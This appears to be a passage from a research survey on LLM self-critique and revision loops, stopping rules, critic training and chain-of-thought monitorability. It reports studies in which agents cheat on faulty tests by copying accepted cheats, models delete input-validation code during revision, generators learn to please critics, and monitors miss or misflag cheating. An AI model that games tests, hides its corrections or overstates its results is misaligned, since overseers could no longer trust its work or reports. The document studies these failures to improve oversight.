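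Later models did better in a similar test. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran ten rounds on 24 programs. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of runs ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. For newer models, the researchers counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, which makes GPT-4o look worse by comparison. Those vulnerabilities increased in 10.5% of runs with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. On average, their number barely changed with Claude and fell slightly with DeepSeek.

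The analysis tool missed another kind of damage. After a request to simplify a program, the model deleted a function that checked what users typed in. The remaining code matched no known pattern of vulnerability, so the tool reported nothing wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, which reviewed the programs separately, reported more reliability problems at the end than at the start in 42% to 53% of runs. Its reports may include false alarms. (Some systems add checks that reject revisions which remove protections.)

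Loops that target security tend to improve it. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) asked five coding models to criticise and repair the security of their own code. The share of secure programs rose by 6.0 percentage points in the first round, 1.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third, although later rounds occasionally undid earlier repairs. In the GPT-4o experiment, requests to improve security led to the fewest vulnerabilities, but the programs still ended up less secure than they began. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that repeated repair was more reliable for a single file than for a whole project, where a change can affect many other parts.

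Repeated editing damages ordinary documents too. According to *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage done by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage done by Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models mostly introduced errors into the content they kept. A changed date or condition in a document of the right length is harder to notice than a missing page, and an overseer may have to compare the document with the original to find it.

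### Accepted work as a precedent

In most loops, each draft builds on earlier work that the model can still see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how seeing earlier work affects an agent's willingness to cheat. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions told agents not to special-case the test and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

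When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, where each agent could read its teammates' submissions, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open-weight models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

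In a condition that closely resembles a revision loop, Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own previous attempt, and 72 of 84 agents copied it. When the same cheat appeared to be a teammate's, all 84 copied it. An agent's own earlier work can therefore influence it almost as strongly as a teammate's.

Agents sometimes cheated even after seeing a cheat rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. In another experiment, telling agents that an audit had overturned the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission and that the cheat also shows the agent a method that works. The second explanation would also apply to rejected work. Self-Refine and similar loops keep every earlier draft in the revision prompt, so a shortcut that the critic rejected in round one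 is still in the prompt in round four.

Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the figures were 39% and 32%, which is another reason to consider a fresh context between tasks. But in large networks of agents, where no submission was marked as accepted, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

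Each task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results do not show how often an agent would produce the first cheat in ordinary use, or whether milder faults, such as an unsupported assumption in a report, spread the same way.

### When to stop

Every loop needs a stopping rule, and the common ones protect against different problems. The simplest is a fixed number of rounds, which limits cost and prevents the loop from running forever but doesn't protect against revisions that make the output worse.

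The resources each round uses can justify stopping even when revision is still helping. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that each extra round improved the output less than the one before but used about the same resources. A rule that stopped once quality reached a calculated threshold did better than a fixed number of rounds. Kang and colleagues cut reasoning short once a model had produced a few plausible answers, which reduced the amount of text by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%.

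Stopping when the critic accepts protects good drafts from unnecessary revision, but it depends on the critic's judgement. In *RefineBench* (2025), when models controlled the stopping point, most stopped after three or four turns, although even the best fully met the requirements on fewer than 32% of tasks. A stricter critic would keep the loop going longer but also send more good drafts back for revision.

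Another option is to stop when successive versions hardly differ. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that changes shrank quickly over the rounds and then settled at a low level, and recommends stopping once they stay small. This avoids pointless rewording, but it doesn't test whether the text is right, since the clinic's report would settle on 15% as readily as on 13%.

Wu and colleagues designed two rules to keep revision from making answers worse. The first estimates the chance that the current draft is right and stops revising when that chance reaches CS / (1 − CL + CS), the same limit as before. Past that point, another round is more likely to break the draft than to fix it. The rule needs estimates of both rates, which the researchers obtained from up to 300 labelled examples of drafts before and after revision.

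The second rule keeps the best draft so far. The critic votes on each draft eight times, and a new draft replaces the old one only if it wins by at least five votes. The table shows the share of correct final answers in three settings, two of which used mismatched prompts to make revision harmful.

| Setting | No revision | Always five rounds | Stop at the estimated limit | Keep the best draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
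| Qwen 3B, helpful revision | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3B, harmful revision | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, harmful revision | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

Requiring five rounds worked best when revision helped and was disastrous when it did not. The estimated limit failed in the Llama setting because the critic accepted right and wrong drafts at nearly the same rate, which made the estimates useless. Keeping the best draft was the safest choice, but it gave up about half the available improvement when revision helped. The models were small and the harmful conditions artificial, so the results show how the rules can fail, but not how often they do. Even with a critic that distinguished right from wrong answers well, five compulsory rounds reduced accuracy on the same kind of maths problem from 72.7% to 9.7%.

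None of these rules detects a critic that the loop has learned to please. For that, someone has to score the drafts with something that played no part in the revisions, such as unused test cases, a judge in a fresh context or a person. A judge can also commit to its own answer before it sees the draft. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which studied models in training rather than a revision loop, this reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. (Developers can also train critics whose scores follow accuracy more closely.)

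Side effects need a different safeguard, because a new judge with the old criteria would also miss them. Shukla and colleagues recommend that a developer review the code after at most three rounds without human involvement. That number comes from one older model and ten programs, but the reason for a limit is more general. After three rounds, a reviewer can still compare the code with a version that somebody has checked, but after ten, little of that version may remain.

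## Training models to critique and revise themselves

A stopping rule has to work with the loop's existing generator and critic, but developers can also train both models for their roles, and they have tried several ways since 2022. The hard part is choosing what to reward. A bad choice can produce a generator that never changes its first answer or a critic that invents faults. Even successful training can make oversight harder, because less of the correction may appear in the trace.

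### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a revision loop to produce training data. They started with a model they had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. When one prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify what was harmful about its answer and to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new version called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

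Each critique followed one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of about 183,000 prompts, then trained a new model on the revised answers. Each training example contained the original prompt and a revision, but not the first answer or the critique, so the new model learned to give answers like the revised ones straight away. A second stage used reinforcement learning, with a model judging which of two answers was less harmful.

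Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique was necessary by telling the model to revise its answer without critiquing it first. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. Many of the critiques from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but an inaccurate critique is a poor explanation of what a good revision fixed.

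*Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to improve its own answers. After training, the model's answers improved more when it revised them directly than when it wrote an evaluation first. The researchers attributed this to the model's limited ability to evaluate itself. Another model scored the answers, so the comparison depends on that model's preferences.

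### Why simple training can teach a model not to revise

The obvious way to train a model to correct itself is to show it examples of successful corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model attempted each maths problem twice, and was told before the second attempt that its solution might contain an error. The last two columns below are percentages of all problems.

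| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers left alone | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same pairs, plus right answers left alone | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
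| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

A model trained only on successful corrections continued to change right answers to wrong ones, because every example had taught it to change something. Adding examples in which a right answer was left unchanged reduced this problem, but in one case the model stopped correcting wrong answers as well as spoiling right ones.

The examples also came from the model as it was before training. As training on the paired answers continued, the model got better at correcting those first attempts but worse at correcting its new ones. Training on a fixed set of attempts, like testing on one, misses the errors the model currently makes.

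Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on its own current answers. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only a correct second answer, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow, and soon the model rarely changed its answer. They explain that a model can earn equal reward on the training problems by learning to improve its answer between attempts or by learning to give the best possible first answer and repeat it. The second strategy does not require finding errors, the skill at which untrained models are weakest.

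Their method, SCoRe, makes the second strategy less attractive in two stages. The first stage rewards a right second answer but penalises the model if its first answers drift from those it gave before training, so the only way to earn more is to revise better. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

bonus = α × (second score − first score)

Here a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. Changing a wrong answer to a right one adds a further α to the score, and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α, where α is a positive number, ideally above 1.

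In theory, the bonus can favor a wrong first attempt. Over both attempts, two right answers earn 2 and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, so when α is above 1, the model would earn the most by making a mistake and then fixing it. There is no sign of this in the averages, since first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. But anyone who rewards improvement between drafts should check that the first drafts are not getting worse.

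Before SCoRe training, the model's accuracy fell 11.2 points between its first and second attempts; afterward, it rose 4.4 points. The model had mainly learned to leave right answers alone, which accounted for 14.4 points of the 15.6-point change. Fixing more wrong answers accounted for the other 1.2. On programming problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe improved from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, and it fixed many more errors than it had before training. Both models are now old, and Kumar and colleagues trained them for only one round of revision.

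If a model's second draft repeats its first, an overseer can't tell from the repetition alone whether the model checked the first draft and found nothing wrong, or learned in training to repeat its answers.

### A critic that can earn full marks for invented flaws

SCoRe needs an answer key during training, but a mathematical proof often has no final answer to check, and a right answer can rest on faulty reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a critic to judge proofs, then uses the critic's scores to train a proof generator.

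They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw 0. The critic learned to list the problems in a proof and then give it one of these scores. If s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the critic's, the critic's reward was:

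score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

A critic that gives 0.5 to a proof worth 0 earns 0.5, and one that gives the same score as the mathematician earns 1. (The critic also had to follow a fixed format, or it earned nothing.)

Rewarding a critic only for matching a mathematician's score can reinforce false objections. Suppose the mathematician scores a proof 0 because step 3 divides by a quantity that could be zero. A critic that also gives 0, but objects to a valid step 7, gets the full reward. Training then reinforces the whole response, including the false objection. In a revision loop, the generator would try to repair step 7 and leave step 3 as it was.

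Shao and colleagues added a second critic to check the first one's critiques. Mathematicians scored a set of critiques by whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and the second critic learned to predict those ratings. The first critic's reward became a product:

critic's reward = format × score reward × second critic's rating

Because the reward terms are multiplied together, a critique that gives the right score but invents a flaw now earns little or nothing. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before.

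Some of the rise could be reward hacking, because the first critic was trained to satisfy the same second critic that measured the rise. Mathematicians' ratings of the later critiques would be better evidence. The check also covers only the flaws that the critic reports. If a proof has two fatal flaws, a critique can justify a score of 0 by accurately describing one without mentioning the other.

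*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how often models reach a right verdict for a wrong reason. Leading models judged university-level proofs that experts had annotated. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation.

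### Rewarding the generator for admitting errors

When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the critic easily found flaws. Other researchers found the same leniency in models rating their own work, and Shao and colleagues tried to remove it through training.

They required the generator to follow each proof with a self-assessment in the critic's format, ending in a score. The critic scored the proof, and the second critic's rating procedure was applied to the self-assessment. The reward combined the two parts:

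reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score is itself the product of two numbers, one for how close the generator's score was to the critic's and one for how accurately the generator described the proof's problems. The table shows the reward for several cases, assuming the format is correct and the description of the problems gets full marks.

| Critic's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
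|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0.00 |

A false claim of success would usually earn even less than the table shows, because the generator's account of the problems would also be wrong. Admitting a fatal flaw earns 0.24 instead of nothing, but a correct proof earns far more, so the generator gains most by finding and fixing its errors before it answers. The prompt also tells the generator that it may report problems it could not resolve, and that the worst response is a wrong solution that it calls correct.

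Two features of this reward limit what an overseer can conclude from the self-assessment. First, it favours claiming success whenever success is more likely than not. Suppose the generator estimates a 60% chance that the critic will give its proof 1 and a 40% chance that it will give 0. Claiming a perfect score earns 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 on average for the self-assessment, while claiming 0.5 earns 0.12. A self-awarded 1 may therefore indicate only that the proof is probably right.

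The generator's reward measures its agreement with the critic. If the critic misses a flaw in a proof, the generator earns the full 1.00 by claiming that the proof is perfect and would lose reward by reporting the flaw.

Shao and colleagues tried to keep the critic ahead of the generator by retraining it on the generator's new proofs. These proofs needed labels, and in the last two rounds of training an automatic procedure replaced the mathematicians who had provided them. The critic examined each proof many times, and the second critic checked every reported problem. If enough critiques with the lowest score survived the check, the proof received that score, and if no reported problem survived, it received 1. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to experts. The labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks, but a flawed proof would have become a training example of a sound one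 if every examination had missed the flaw.

The finished system reached gold-medal level at two olympiads. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad it solved four and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the system's own critic.

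One trained model acted as both generator and critic in this search. It started with 64 proofs of each problem, wrote 64 critiques of each proof, and revised the most promising ones for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it typically identified the real faults in its own proof. Self-critique can therefore be reliable after enough training, at least in a field with strict rules and with thousands of critiques per problem. The competition scores do not measure how much the second critic contributed to this success.

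### A critic that learns from the reference solution

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, May 2026) describes a way to train a critic without expert ratings of critiques, which are expensive. A model that cannot find the flaw in a solution can often find it when given a correct solution for comparison. The model with the correct solution can then teach the same model to find flaws without one.

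The method works as follows:

1. The generator attempts a problem, often unsuccessfully.
2. The critic in training, or student, sees the problem and the attempt, and writes a verdict and feedback.
3. A second copy of the model, the teacher, also sees the reference solution. At each point in the student's critique, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next words.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A separate reward encourages correct verdicts.

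The student has to write its own critiques during training because it will do the same after training, when it has no reference solutions. When Wu and Raghunathan instead trained it to copy the teacher's critiques, it did not improve.

They tested the method with Qwen3-8B as both generator and critic, on maths problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time. The untrained critic's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. GPT-3.5 showed the same divergence on essays, but here the drafts could be checked against an answer key, which confirmed that they were not improving. When the two critics accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained critic were three to five times as likely to be right.

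The largest gains were on science questions. The table shows the percentage answered correctly, grouped by how often Qwen3-8B had solved each question before.

| System | Never solved before | Solved less than 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no critic | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained critic | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained critic | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no critic | 8.9 | 25.1 |
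| Qwen3-235B, no critic | 8.0 | 23.6 |

The comparison with the larger models favours the loop, since Qwen3-8B had up to 20 rounds and the others answered once. The questions were also ones that Qwen3-8B in particular did badly on. The untrained critic is the fairer comparison because it had the same number of rounds, and it added almost nothing.

Wu and Raghunathan also tested how much feedback helps beyond knowing whether an answer is right. They told the generator truthfully whether each maths answer was right and varied only the feedback. On the easier of two groups of problems, the untrained critic's feedback raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare notice that the answer was wrong, and the trained critic's feedback added another 3.2. In Verma's experiment with small coding models, by contrast, test output was no more useful than a bare notice of failure. This may be because an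 explanation of a flawed argument is more useful than the output of a failed test.

The trained critic could still reach a correct verdict with bad reasoning. On a problem about how far to correct a watch that loses time, it rightly rejected the answer, but it objected to an elapsed time of 140 hours and then gave the correct elapsed time as 140 hours. An overseer who followed this explanation would have looked for an error in a correct step.

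### Why a second critic helped in one experiment and not another

Wu and Raghunathan also tested DeepSeek's idea of rewarding a critic for critiques that a second critic approves. They used GPT-5.2 as the second critic because they had no access to DeepSeek's. This reward had little effect on the loop's accuracy.

The two results are compatible, because the experiments differ in at least four ways:

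- **The second critic.** DeepSeek's had trained on mathematicians' ratings of critiques. GPT-5.2 had no such training for the task, and may have approved plausible objections that were wrong.
- **The measure.** Shao and colleagues reported better critiques. Wu and Raghunathan looked for more correct final answers, which also requires the generator to use the critiques well.
- **The critic in training.** DeepSeek's was a far larger model than Qwen3-8B. A reward can only reinforce good critiques that the model already writes occasionally, and a small model may write too few on hard problems. A teacher with the reference solution can guide every word.
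- **The task.** An invented flaw matters a great deal when the proof is the product. It matters less when only the final answer counts, since the generator may reach the right answer anyway.

The experiments do not show which difference mattered most, but Kong and colleagues' results suggest that the information given to the second critic is important. When they rewarded a critic only for correct verdicts, the share of invalid proofs it rejected rose from 51.6% to 67.3%. When they also rewarded its explanations, as graded by a second critic, the share rose to 72.1%. The second critic could see the experts' annotations while grading, which made its job much easier. However, the test contained only 94 proofs, so the extra 4.8 points represent at most five proofs.

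An external check can replace the second critic when the alleged fault is easy to test. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic predicts the single most likely fault, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input that will crash a program. A separate validator then checks whether the fault is real. Training rewards the critic if it is and the generator if it is not, so the critic gains nothing by inventing faults. On eight-sentence biographies, the method raised factual accuracy from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed almost six times as many checks. The method does not work for faults that no available tool can confirm, such as a misreading of what the client wanted.

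### Correction moves into the first draft

The most important result for oversight came from training the generator. Wu and Raghunathan started with a version of Qwen3-8B that they had already trained by ordinary reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. They then trained it inside the loop, keeping the trained critic fixed. The model wrote a draft, revised it using the critic's feedback, and earned a reward if the final answer matched the answer key.

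The generator became better at using feedback, as the researchers expected, but its first drafts also improved. On the hard problems, the share of first drafts with the right answer rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, with no critic in the test. On the problems that the original model had never solved, the share rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. The same amount of extra training without the loop produced no gain.

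The generator's first drafts improved even without a good critic. In another experiment, it trained using its own critiques, with no training in how to critique and no access to a reference solution. Its first-draft success across both groups of problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% when it trained with the better critic. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising revision. This may be because a correct first draft earns the full reward and ends the loop as soon as the critic accepts it, so training in the loop still rewards good first drafts.

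Other experiments suggest that the effect is common but not automatic. SCoRe raised first-attempt accuracy along with revision, and Kang and colleagues found that training on solutions with more checking mainly improved a model's first answers. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found the opposite on most of their tasks. They trained a small Llama model over two turns, with a much larger model criticising the first. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, its first answers were right 35.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% after ordinary training without critiques. (On one other type of puzzle, the two-turn training did raise first-answer accuracy, from 12.5% to 95.0%.)

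Song and colleagues then trained the model to give its revised answers on the first try, much as Anthropic had done in 2022. On the truth-teller puzzles, first-answer accuracy rose to 80.2%. A second method, which trained the model to predict the critiques, raised it to 88.0%. The gains on competition maths were much smaller. Developers want good first answers because users prefer them and because every round of revision costs money.

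These figures measure accuracy, not what the models wrote, so we can only infer how this training changes the trace. Before training in the loop, a model might write a faulty draft, receive a critique that names the fault, and fix it, and an overseer could read all three steps. After training, the first draft may already be right, in which case the trace may no longer show the fault or its correction.

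This could happen because the model has stopped making the error, in which case the overseer loses little, or because it still considers the wrong approach but rejects it before writing the draft. A reasoning model might record that rejection in its chain of thought, but training that grades the reasoning itself could make such a record less candid.

The clinic's report shows how an overseer could lose a useful warning sign. In the original run, the first draft used the wrong denominator and the critique corrected it. The final figure was still wrong, but the exchange showed that the system had trouble deciding whom to count, which might have led a careful overseer to open the table. A generator trained on many such reports might exclude the missed appointments from the start, write 15% in its first draft and receive immediate approval. The trace would no longer show that difficulty, but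 the report could still mistakenly count appointments as patients.

The source of the reward affects how likely such a mistake is to survive. Wu and Raghunathan rewarded answers that matched a key, so a wrong answer received no reward even if the critic approved it. DeepSeek's generator got its reward from the critic, so training can favour proofs whose flaws the critic misses. Few reports, plans or summaries come with an answer key, so developers who train on such work will probably have to rely on a critic's score. If the same critic then approves the system's work in ordinary use, its approval is weak evidence that the work is good, because the generator was trained to obtain it.

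To measure how much correction has disappeared, a developer could give the model the same tasks before and after training and count the errors each version writes down and then fixes. If the count falls much faster than the number of wrong final outputs, a trace with few corrections no longer suggests that the work was easy or the result is sound.

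## What plans and drafts show an overseer

A trace with few corrections can still help an overseer. Before it returns an output, a system may write a plan, one or more drafts and a record of its reasoning, and each can contain something the output lacks. The table shows what an overseer of the clinic's report might find in each. The reasoning is a hypothetical addition to the example.

| Text | What it can show | Example from the clinic |
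|---|---|---|
| Plan | The goal and assumptions the system adopted | Each row of the table is one patient. |
| Earlier draft | A fault or detail that revision later removed | The table lists 1,200 patients. |
| Reasoning | A doubt, or an option the system considered and dropped | Some names may repeat, but checking would take another step. |

If the clinic's manager knows that it has about 1,000 patients, the manager would see that the first draft's count of 1,200 must be wrong. The revision's count of 960 is plausible. The critic was right to exclude the missed appointments, but the correction also removed the clearest sign of the remaining error.

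### People approving plans

Many agents show a plan and wait for approval before they act. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. The analysis covered 248 online participants, who completed six everyday tasks in a simulated environment with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three had flaws. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, check and correct each action as the agent took it, do both, or do neither. All of them answered whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

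The table covers the participants who could not edit, so they all judged the same plans. The ranges span two groups, and the last column gives the agent's results when nobody intervened.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
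| Set alarms | Sound | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, about 87% of participants trusted the flawed plans, and about 87% trusted the sound ones. Their approval was therefore almost no help in telling which plans had flaws.

Some of that trust was more reasonable than it appears, because the question was about the outcome and the agent usually paid the credit card bill correctly despite the flaw in its plan. The currency task is the clearest case of unjustified trust. The user wanted two exchanges and the plan put both in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. A tutorial had explained this limit of one action per step to the participants.

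Approving a plan cannot catch mistakes the agent makes when carrying it out. For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Across the experiment, about a third of the tasks with a high-quality plan still ended in a wrong result. Letting people check each action raised the success rate on the trip only from 6% to 23%, so most of them missed the mismatch too.

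After participants edited the flawed currency plan, 10% to 13% of those tasks succeeded, a small improvement. But editing lowered the average quality of the sound plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. On the alarm task, correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Like models that revise good drafts, the participants had little to fix and many chances to introduce errors. Editing also increased participants' mental effort and lowered their confidence in the plans.

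He and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the plans because the plans were clearly structured and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The participants were crowd workers offered a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and no real money was at risk, so a professional might read more carefully. The agent is also obsolete, and newer models probably write plans with fewer flaws, but those flaws may be harder to notice.

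Plans are worth reading because a wrong assumption in one can pass every later check. A general request for approval is a weak way to catch such an assumption, since an overseer asked whether the clinic's plan looks sensible will probably say yes. It is more useful to ask whether each row represents one patient, because the overseer can check that against the table.

### Drafts and abandoned options

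An early draft can show a fault that later rewording hides. Google DeepMind's mathematical agents sometimes rewrote a flawed argument until their reviewers no longer detected the error. When this happens, an overseer is more likely to find the error in the rejected draft than in the final one.

Drafts can also appear inside a model's reasoning. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards for training a model with 7 billion parameters to translate mathematical statements into Lean. The model could cheat by writing a trivial statement that compiles but leaves out the mathematics.

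| Training reward | Reasoning with a self-correction | Accurate translations | Compiles but inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The translation compiles | 0% | 13.6% | 85.1% |
| It compiles and a judge finds it accurate | 0.52% | 34.1% | 7.2% |
| It compiles, a monitor approves the reasoning, and the reasoning makes the output predictable | 4.76% | 23.3% | 25.8% |

With the reward in the last row, 53% of the reasoning records contained the complete final translation, compared with none under the accuracy reward. The translation typically began 58% of the way through the reasoning and ended at 78%, which left room to revise it. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the model was using its reasoning to draft the translation.

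However, visible self-correction was not a sign of better work. The model that visibly corrected itself most often wrote fewer accurate translations than the model trained for accuracy, which almost never showed corrections. Even the first model showed corrections in fewer than 5% of cases. When the researchers deleted the copied translations from the reasoning, the accuracy of a monitor (a second model that looks for cheating) barely changed, from 51.2% to 51.6%, so the drafts had not helped it. But the monitor never saw the final translation, so it could not compare the two versions as a person with both could.

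Abandoned attempts can also cause false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried a shortcut, reversed it and submitted honest work. The monitor flagged the work as cheating because of the abandoned shortcut. An overseer who finds a bad idea in a draft or in the reasoning still has to check whether it reached the output.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

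A model's reasoning can help an overseer even if it is not a true account of how the model reached its answer. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output, and monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or catch the behaviour in question. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use two case studies to argue that evidence for either property does not establish the other.

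In one study, a model with 14 billion parameters looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with identifying a vulnerability. Removing that pattern changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random patterns changed 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning step was connected to the answer, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

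Three OpenAI models then judged the same model's analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Although they saw the code, the full reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, their majority verdict was right only 42% of the time. Always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, all three accepted a technically impossible claim that certain characters in a string would make a program overflow its memory.

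The other case study had the opposite result. Models answered factual questions, sometimes with a hint attributed to an authority, and a monitor correctly identified which answers the hint had changed. Seven kinds of internal analysis could not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so it remained unknown whether the reasoning was faithful. A simple rule based only on the final answers did as well as the monitor, which makes the monitor's success less impressive.

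An overseer looking for faults mainly needs monitorability. A reader with the table can find the error from the sentence "Each row is one patient", whether or not that sentence influenced the calculation. An overseer who is reassured by finding nothing suspicious also needs the reasoning to include everything that mattered. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this coverage, meaning that the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. They also score legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text. Several leading models scored highly on both in October 2025.

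The information-theory paper by Anwar and colleagues explains why even informative reasoning may not reveal a particular fault. Let X be the task, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property that the overseer cares about, such as whether a report counts appointments as patients. I(O; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output when the reader already knows the task. It has two parts:

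I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

I(Y; Z | X) measures the information the reasoning gives about the property, and I(O; Z | Y, X) measures the information it gives about everything else in the output. If the clinic's model reasons only about rounding and wording, a reader could predict much of the report but learn nothing about how the model counts patients, so I(Y; Z | X) would be zero. The paper proves that reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)) over that of one that sees only the task, so in this case it could not improve accuracy.

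A real monitor can fall short of the ideal because it can't interpret the reasoning, or because it interprets the reasoning correctly but misjudges the property. The three OpenAI models that accepted the impossible overflow seem to have failed in the second way.

In this framework the property depends only on the task and the output, so an overseer who could judge outputs perfectly would never need to see the reasoning. Real overseers have limited time and skill, and they may spot a fault much more easily in a sentence of reasoning than in a finished report or a thousand lines of code.

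### Reading reasoning and reading actions

In 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a set of tests and used them to measure how much a monitor gains from seeing a model's reasoning. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. In some tests, the researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor judges whether it influenced the answer. In others, the monitor identifies which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether its output has a measurable property, such as containing code that cheats on its tests.

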